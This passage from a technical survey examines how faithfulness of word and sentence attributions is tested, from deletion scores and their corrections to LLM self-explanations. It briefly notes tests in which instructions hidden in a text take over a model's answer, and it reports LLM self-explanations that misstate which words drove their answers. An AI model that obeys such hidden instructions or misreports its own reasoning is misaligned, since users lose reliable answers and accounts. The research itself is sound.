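| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |

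Leave-one-out does better than the gradient's L2 norm on both deletion scores and worse on both new ones. The sensitivity result is unsurprising, because a gradient measures the effect of small changes to an embedding, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a word. The deletion scores matter more for judging how a classifier copes with missing words, and sensitivity matters more if the concern is subtle tampering. Yin and colleagues likewise advise choosing a method by the notion of faithfulness that fits the purpose.

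The new tests also have weaknesses. An altered embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so the input is still unfamiliar to the model, though less badly damaged. A program that ranked words by their position in the sentence would get a perfect stability score. The team's own method, which lowers the model's confidence through a series of small gradient steps, came first on both new tests, but it won the sensitivity test partly because that test searches for harmful changes in almost the same way.

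### Soft deletion and its correction

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the size of the importance scores, so two methods that highlight the same words get the same result. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) replaced full deletion with soft deletion, which damages each word's embedding in proportion to the word's score.

Let $a_i$ be the score of word $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Soft sufficiency keeps each number in the word's embedding with probability $a_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness does the same, but with a probability of $1-a_i$ of keeping each number. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so a word with a score of 0.75 keeps about 576 of them in the first test and 192 in the second.

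Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity on four datasets with five explanation methods. Soft comprehensiveness averaged 0.529, compared with 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency averaged 0.462, compared with 0.349 for ordinary sufficiency. The soft versions scored lower than the ordinary ones only for sufficiency on news topics and for comprehensiveness on MultiRC.

The gains are clear, but the starting point was poor, and even soft sufficiency ranked the real explanation first in fewer than half of the pairs. Ties may partly explain this, because these versions of the scores treat any rise in confidence as no change.

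Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raised another possible reason. It examined a version of soft deletion for models that write text, which Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024. This version keeps or removes whole words at random, using each word's score as the probability, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. In the sufficiency test, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which alone can make its explanation look more sufficient. In the comprehensiveness test, the same method removes more of the text.

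The effect was large for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews. In this version, higher sufficiency is better:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Value zeroing blanks out one word at a time inside the network, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients and attention. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM because they kept the most words. The random explanations in the 2023 test may have had the same advantage, since random numbers between 0 and 1 average one half, while an explanation with a few high scores averages much less.

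Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The uncorrected test keeps 1.5 words on average for the first method and 1.07 for the second. If the target is to keep half the words on average, the first method's scores stay as they are, and the second's are raised to the power 0.5, which makes them identical to the first's. The power never changes the order of the words, so the correction removes only the difference in scale.

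The team repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and computed the area under the curve. Random scores now came last on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama (0.427) and Mistral-7B (0.365). The best method varied by model. DeepLIFT led narrowly on Llama (0.505), gradient × input and plain gradients tied for first on Mistral (0.467), and attention led on Llama-3.1-70B.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but this result is fragile. Its lead on the smaller Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores are several times higher than on the other four datasets. Over those four, it falls behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. The team also tried several layer counts for Grad-ELLM on each model and dataset and kept the one that scored best on these same measures. On Mistral, random scores had a higher average comprehensiveness (0.499)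 than plain gradients (0.490), so even the corrected score doesn't reliably separate explanations from noise.

### Why scores don't transfer between models

Some researchers have used faithfulness scores to compare models. They explain two classifiers with the same method and call the one with the higher score more interpretable. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, argue that this comparison mostly measures how each classifier reacts to masked text.

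One faithfulness score, called fidelity, is calculated by masking the words of a text, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, until the prediction changes. Fidelity is one minus the average share of words masked by that point. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 0.903 and 0.907, but fidelity was 0.304 for BERT and 0.118 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction did not change at any stage of the masking for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

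An earlier study suggested that low scores of this kind might mean RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably a strength, because about 91% of the comments are harmless and hiding words in a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic.

Masking the words that a good explanation ranks highest does not always change the predicted label. In the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered a classifier's confidence in "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. The explanation had ranked the most influential words first, but it gets the lowest possible fidelity score because the label stayed the same.

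Fidelity also changed unpredictably when the team trained the classifiers on texts that others had edited to fool them. BERT's fidelity on ordinary online comments from the Civil Comments dataset rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on the kind of edit, but fidelity hardly changed on SST-2. Earlier, smaller experiments had suggested that such training generally raises these scores.

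Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show in *Normalized AOPC* that two models can get different scores even when their explanations are perfect. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in a model's output as a program removes words one at a time until none are left. The program removes the highest-scoring words first for comprehensiveness and the lowest-scoring words first for this version of sufficiency, where a smaller fall is better.

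In one example, two models each compute their output by adding a fixed amount for every word present, so those amounts are the correct attributions. Both models output 1.0 for the full text.

| Model | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Removing the words one by one, from most to least important, lowers model A's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. Model B's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Model B scores better only because it relies mostly on one word.

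The highest possible comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines words. In another example, the output is 0.7 if either of two words is present, plus 0.3 if either of two others is. No order of removal gives this model a comprehensiveness above 0.6. If both words in a pair must be present for the pair to count, the highest possible value is 0.925.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can produce for that model and text:

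$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

The correct explanations of models A and B now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. An imperfect explanation with a raw comprehensiveness of 0.725 gets 0.90 for model A but 0.68 for model B.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

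The team then used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order stays the same, to measure how much normalising changed the rankings of six classifiers. On longer Yelp reviews, τ was 0.87 for comprehensiveness and 0.47 for sufficiency. On news topics, it was 0.25 for comprehensiveness. Rankings of explanation methods within one model changed much less, with τ between 0.81 and 0.99. So the raw scores can be used to choose between LIME and gradients for one classifier, provided the other objections don't apply, but not to decide which classifier's explanations are more faithful.

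Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare models by unnormalised scores. One is Hase and colleagues' study of training on missing words, although they had warned against preferring models with higher scores.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. With BERT on a fast graphics card, it took about a minute for a hundred-word text, using a beam search of width five. The news classifiers needed a beam width of 1,000 for stable results.

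Normalising doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and may add to it. As in Hase and colleagues' argument about inflated scores, the search for the highest value may find deletions that work only because the leftover text is strange. A faithful explanation would then score well below the maximum. This could account for some of the differences that remained after normalising. For example, DecompX, an explanation method designed for Transformers, scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness on the Yelp reviews with a BERT trained on IMDB, but 0.44 with a RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest instead that RoBERTa fits the explanation methods' assumptions less well, but they haven't tested this.

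### Raising a score without changing the explanation

If scores depend on how a model treats fragments, someone can raise them by changing only that. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this with a program wrapped around an ordinary classifier. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.)

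1. Train a detector to tell whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. For the last two, the detector also identifies the label the classifier had predicted.
2. If the text is complete, pass it to the original classifier.
3. If the input contains only the highlighted words, give the predicted label a confidence of 1.
4. If the highlighted words are missing, give the predicted label a confidence of 0.

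Suppose the classifier labels a review positive with a confidence of 0.7, and deleting the highlighted words lowers that to 0.4. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the wrapper, the confidence after deletion is 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82. The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4, and its predictions and explanations for complete reviews were typically unchanged. Random highlights went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME without the wrapper. (The paper gives exactly the same results for random highlights on film reviews and on BoolQ, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

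The wrapped classifier is a new model, and its output does collapse when the highlighted words are removed, as a defender of comprehensiveness could point out. But users want to know how a model handles a complete review, and the collapse doesn't explain that for either model. A classifier can also behave oddly on fragments without a deliberate wrapper. The detector's success is also direct evidence that fragments are easy to distinguish from ordinary texts.

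Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which scores rationales with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. It was meant to catch selectors that encode the label in what they select, as with the punctuation marks in the beer reviews, but two simple codes got the best possible scores. Training on masked texts prepares the model to score fragments, but it doesn't ensure that a high-scoring fragment contains a reason for the label.

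### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can tell a user how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers explanation methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
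- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

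Suppose the user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near the current input, such as rising or falling with the feature. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of a correct answer in the two cases, for whatever rule the user applies to the scores. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

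For example, when a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score as the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two loan models use only income, and both give an applicant a 0.6 chance of approval and average 0.4 over all applicants. Income then gets a score of 0.2 in both. Yet a small rise in income could improve the applicant's chances under one model and reduce them under the other. The models' outputs for much richer or poorer applicants can differ in a way that keeps the averages equal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any two local behaviours and any score.

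The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails for most trained networks. The team therefore ran experiments with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

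Several cases fall outside the theorem. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and plain gradients give the right answer for sufficiently small changes. Leave-one-out isn't complete, because its scores don't have to add up to the effect of removing all the words, as with "superb, brilliant". It does directly measure the effect of removing one word.

The proof assumes continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. That extension doesn't cover a word that is either present or absent, which has only two values. The same kind of mistake is still possible for such words. For example, "bad" in "not bad" has a Shapley value of zero even though deleting it changes the prediction.

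*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the "Rashomon property", which broadly means that equally good models can rely on different features. Lean, a proof checker, has verified the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. That figure grows exponentially with the number of features.

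A narrow question about a text can take much less computation to answer. A developer who suspects that an actor's name affects a review's label can substitute twenty other names and run the classifier on each version. This test requires no attribution, although a heatmap may have led the developer to suspect the name.

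## Deletion tests on large language models, from 2023

A chat model answers a question with sentences instead of a label from a fixed list, so there is no single confidence for a deletion method to track. Most methods track the probability of the answer that the model has already written. After each deletion, the program feeds in the damaged prompt followed by the original answer, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. If $C$ is the prompt and the answer $R$ consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$, then

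$$p(R \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(r_t \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

These products are tiny, so programs usually work with logarithms. If each token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. If a deletion lowers each token's probability to 0.8, the total falls by a factor of about 360, although no single token has changed much. To explain one sentence of the answer, the program multiplies only that sentence's probabilities and leaves the earlier sentences in place.

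Measuring the probability of the same answer after each deletion makes deletions comparable, but that probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. Suppose a model writes "He died in 1990" with a probability of 0.6. After a deletion, its most likely answer becomes "His death came in 1990", and the probability of the original wording falls to 0.1. The deleted text will look important, although the model still gives the same date.

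Each deletion also requires running a large model on a long prompt. Scoring every word of a document by leave-one-out could take thousands of runs, so many programs delete whole sentences, paragraphs or documents instead.

When a company's interface returns only text, researchers cannot read the model's probabilities. For such models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a substitute network on the model's prompts and answers. They use it to train another network that picks out the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of an answer, without further calls to the original model. The explanations are only as good as the substitute, which may link sentences merely because they share a topic, although Rezaee and colleagues designed the training to discourage this.

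### Filling the gaps with plausible words

ReAGent explains one generated token at a time and replaces words instead of deleting them. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, describe this procedure:

1. Give every token of the prompt a random score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts for those positions.
3. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the generated token.
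4. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the score of every replaced token, and subtract it from the score of every other token.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the generated token is still among the model's three most probable choices, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If a replacement lowers the probability by 0.5, the replaced tokens' scores rise by 1.1 and the other tokens' scores fall by 1.1. Irrelevant tokens sometimes gain too, but over many rounds the tokens that matter should score highest. The program then rescales the scores to add up to 1 and averages three runs.

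In one example, the prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, adds an irrelevant sentence about a phone call, and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,". A version of GPT-2 continued with "Nashville", with or without the irrelevant sentence. ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city". Integrated gradients also identified "Tennessee" but attributed importance to the phone call as well.

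Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent had the best average soft comprehensiveness on all six, though the test did not correct for how much text each method removes.

The plausible words contributed less to this than the design suggests. In the paper's appendix, replacing tokens with random ones gave a higher soft comprehensiveness on every model (for example, 8.17 against 5.11 on the GPT-2 version above). RoBERTa's suggestions mainly made the procedure faster. It stopped after an average of 108 to 364 rounds, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random tokens. Pham and colleagues had likewise found that realistic replacements did little to improve single-word scores on classifiers.

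Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every possible replacement for a token, with weights that come from the explained model itself. If $x$ is the prompt, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, p(R \mid x_{-i}, w)}.$$

This is close to input marginalisation and likewise gives almost no credit to predictable tokens, such as "hot" before "air balloons".

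### A linear fit over sentences

ContextCite adapts LIME to written answers. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use it to find which sentences of a supplied text led a model to make a particular statement:

1. Split the text into sentences and let the model write its answer from the whole text.
2. Keep or delete each sentence with a probability of one half. Do this 32 times.
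3. For each damaged text $v$, compute the probability $p$ of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. Lasso sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones are the scores.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all the damaged texts equal weight.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs, but 32 were enough because only two sentences mattered much. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. The same 32 runs can also be used to explain every other statement in the answer. Even so, an explanation takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer.

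Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the statement's log-probability. They also made new random deletions, added up the scores of the remaining sentences, and checked whether these sums ranked the shortened texts in the same order as the actual probabilities. ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, leave-one-out and a measure of similarity in meaning. It has an advantage on the second test because its formula comes from deletions of the same kind. A user can still check a single explanation with that test by holding back a few deletions and seeing whether the formula predicts their effects.

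Stronger evidence comes from tests in which the team hid instructions in the text to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

The method fails in some predictable cases:

- If several sentences contain the same fact, deleting one changes little, as with "superb, brilliant".
- If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may get no source. The program leaves the first sentence of the answer in place, so the model can still work out the age after the birth year has gone from the text.
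- Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If "Charlie lives in New York" disappears, "He" in the following sentence may now refer to somebody else.
- A sentence that supports a statement gets a low score if the model already knew the fact from its training.

The last result is correct because ContextCite is designed to find text that caused a statement, not text that proves it, so a reader who treats its scores as citations will misunderstand them. When the team scored individual words instead of sentences, the linear formula predicted the effects of deletions less accurately, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

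### Answers that survive a blank input

In 2018, DrQA kept its answer when the question was cut to the single word "did". Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found a more extreme case. They had Mistral-7B label 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, then masked every word and repeated the test, and none of the answers changed. After they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, masking every word changed 68.67% of the answers.

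The flip rate is the share of answers that change. The table shows the flip rate in percent with every word masked, before and after fine-tuning. The task in MedicalBios is to identify a health worker's profession from a short biography.

| Model | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 → 68.67 | 1.70 → 23.00 | 100.00 → 84.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.00 → 57.33 | 0.00 → 19.33 | 71.03 → 72.57 |
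| Llama-3-8B | 79.00 → 81.33 | 1.33 → 29.67 | 67.57 → 73.21 |

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the zeros to the models' strong tendency to give one label by default. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" on more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, and Mistral's accuracy was only 31%, slightly below chance. On MedicalBios, where Mistral was already about 90% accurate, masking everything changed every answer.

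But a default label can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3 had one too and still changed 79% of its e-SNLI answers. The result also depends on how a model labels a blank input. If it gives every blank input the same label, the flip rate equals the share of complete inputs that it labels differently. Llama-2 probably answered "entailment" for both blank pairs and most complete ones, while Llama-3 must usually have labeled blank pairs differently from complete ones.

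The parallel with 2018 is also limited because the team used a different measure. Feng and colleagues tracked confidence, whereas a flip rate counts only changes of label. If masking lowered Mistral's confidence in its answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the flip rate would still be zero. With flip rates of zero, the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, but the words may still have affected the model's confidence.

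### Asking the model which words mattered

A chat model can explain its own answer by listing the words that led to it. An obvious way to test this kind of self-explanation is to delete the listed words and see whether the answer changes.

Huang and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT in 2023 on 100 film review sentences. According to Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, the attempt ran into trouble because ChatGPT's stated confidence was unreliable and the model resisted choosing a label once important words were missing. Madsen and colleagues turned that reluctance into the test:

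1. Ask the model to classify a text, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
2. In a separate conversation, ask for the most important words, such that nobody could classify the text without them.
3. Replace those words with a marker that means "redacted".
4. In a new conversation, ask for the classification again. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

Using separate conversations prevents the model from simply acting consistently with what it has just written. The team also asked models to redact the text themselves, and to edit a text so that its label would change. The edited text is a counterfactual explanation, which is also the subject of *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026).

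Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. Word lists from Llama-2-70B were faithful on a set of simple artificial stories and on a task like SNLI, but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral-7B did far better than any other model. Falcon-40B was best at redacting reviews but poor at counterfactuals. Rewording the request made little difference to Llama-2-70B's results. Madsen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations should not be trusted in general.

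A model can fail this test even if it lists the words it relied on most. If a long review contains ten words of praise and the model lists only the five it relied on most, the other five still reveal the label. That list does not meet the request, which was for enough words to make classification impossible, but the five words may well have mattered. A model could also pass by listing nearly every word, though the team did not see this happen with redactions.

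They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly. Fayyaz and colleagues object that this can discard more than half of a dataset. This restriction also doesn't remove the problem of default labels, and the "unknown" option helps only if the model uses it. If a model always answers "entailment", the texts it gets right are exactly those where "entailment" is correct, and masking won't change its answer on any of them.

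Fayyaz and colleagues therefore compared self-explanations with other methods after fine-tuning, on all the test texts. They told each model how many words to list, namely as many as people had highlighted. They compared the lists with the top words by attention and by two gradient methods, but did not include LIME or leave-one-out. These are the flip rates in percent:

| Dataset and model | Model's own list | Attention | Better gradient method | Random words | Human highlights |
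|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral-7B | 16.33 | 43.67 | 50.00 | 27.00 | 50.00 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2-7B | 33.00 | 31.33 | 46.67 | 26.67 | 50.00 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B | 22.33 | 29.67 | 46.00 | 28.33 | 51.00 |
| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 7.33 | 11.33 | 12.33 | 5.00 | 18.67 |
| FEVER, Llama-2-7B | 8.33 | 9.00 | 12.33 | 7.00 | 14.33 |
| FEVER, Llama-3-8B | 11.33 | 11.33 | 14.00 | 8.67 | 18.00 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral-7B | 8.85 | 12.39 | 16.81 | 2.65 | 14.16 |
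| MedicalBios, Llama-2-7B | 14.16 | 14.16 | 16.81 | 5.31 | 20.35 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-3-8B | 16.07 | 10.71 | 18.75 | 0.89 | 22.32 |

The better gradient method beat the model's own list in all nine cases, but attention beat it in only five. On e-SNLI, the lists from Mistral and Llama-3 did worse than random words. This may be partly because models sometimes list too few words, or words that aren't in the text, so the program masks fewer words.

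Human highlights did best in seven cases and tied for first in another, although the people who made them knew nothing about the models. They marked the words that carry the information needed for the task, and any accurate model is likely to need that information. A good guess about which words matter for the task can therefore produce a high flip rate.

On MedicalBios, fine-tuning lowered nearly all the flip rates for partly masked texts. For Mistral, the rate for human highlights fell from 44.04% to 14.16%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the tuned model learned to use more clues, so the remaining words often sufficed. If so, the rate fell because the clues were redundant, not because the highlights became worse.

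All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the open ones that Fayyaz and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Madsen and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 partly because companies keep changing them, which makes results impossible to reproduce.

### Are the tests themselves unsuitable?

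Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests of this kind don't suit the self-explanations of large language models, because the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified break down:

- The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Removing a comma or changing the spacing can alter an answer, so a flip need not mean that the deleted word mattered.
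- A model may ignore the text and answer from stored knowledge, and then no deletion changes the answer.
- A damaged text can cause a refusal, which reveals little about the original answer.

They also warn that texts rewritten by a model may contain patterns that help it pass.

These are real problems, but stored knowledge is a weak reason to reject the tests. If a model lists five words as the basis for its answer and gives the same answer without them, it is reasonable to doubt the list. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

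Researchers can best answer the other objections by measuring each effect. Rerunning the unchanged prompt shows how often answers change by chance, and Fayyaz and colleagues avoided most of this variation by switching off random sampling. Masking the same number of random words shows how often any damage of that size changes the answer. Masking all the text shows how often the model needs it, and researchers can count refusals separately. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask for much of this themselves, including repeated runs and a separate measure of prompt sensitivity.

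The controls also make results easier to compare. Let $F$ be the flip rate for the highlighted words, $F_{\text{random}}$ the rate for random words and $F_{\text{all}}$ the rate with everything masked. A simple rescaling is

$$\frac{F - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{random}}}.$$

For the fine-tuned Mistral, the better gradient method scores 0.55 on e-SNLI and 0.41 on FEVER. The difference between the two datasets looked much larger in the raw flip rates, which were 50.00% and 12.33%. The model's own lists score −0.26 on e-SNLI and 0.13 on FEVER.

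The rescaling fails for Mistral before fine-tuning. On FEVER, masking random words changed 12.24% of its answers, while masking everything changed only 1.70%. The model sometimes departed from its usual answer when the text was partly masked but returned to it when everything was masked. In such a case, the controls show that the test would give a misleading score and can't be used.

A well-controlled test can show whether the answer depends on the listed words, but no control makes the flip rate a direct measure of how the model handled the intact text. Masking random words damages a text as much as masking the highlighted ones, but in a different way. A model can also use a word that it doesn't need to reach its answer.

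Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness still needs to be tested.

### Forty wins out of forty

New attribution methods still rely on deletion scores as evidence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) reports that its method, CAGE, won all 40 deletion tests on mathematics problems and all 40 on two other datasets.

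CAGE addresses the problem of the man born in 1990, where the prompt affects a later sentence through an earlier one. It starts from any existing method that can score how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the answer's first sentence, "He was born in 1990", depends 0.9 on prompt sentence A and 0.1 on prompt sentence B. The second, "He is 34", depends 0.6 on the first, 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B. The total influence of A on "He is 34" is then

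$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64,$$

and that of B is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$. The direct scores alone would have ranked B above A. If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct scores, the same calculation for answers of any length is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$.

To test it, Walker and Ewetz blanked out prompt sentences one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and tracked the probability of the original output. The 40 comparisons on mathematics combine five base methods, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and two ways of scoring the resulting curve. CAGE lowered the area under the curve by 16% on average, which is good evidence that tracing influence through the answer gives a better order for blanking out sentences.

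The count of wins overstates the evidence. The comparisons share the same problems, and the two scores come from the same kind of deletion, so they are far from 40 independent tests. Each win is over the plain version of the same base method, and ContextCite is not among the competitors. Some wins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 on one of the other datasets. Three of the five base methods compute their scores by blanking out or replacing text, much as the test does. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads and do not claim that it represents the model's internal computation.

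In another test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of the mathematics problems. An explanation scored well if it gave each genuine sentence close to an equal share of the total. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons, and its losses were small. This test doesn't rely on deletion, but it assumes that a model must depend about equally on every sentence in a problem to solve it correctly.

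Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also combine the two kinds of evidence. Their method uses attention, the curvature of the model's output, and the change in its predictions when a token is masked. They evaluate it with the soft-deletion scores from ReAGent, and with paragraphs that join an irrelevant piece of a story to a science passage containing the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words in the science passage, and only words that both marked counted. Because these labels come from two other models' judgments of relevance, agreement with them is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.
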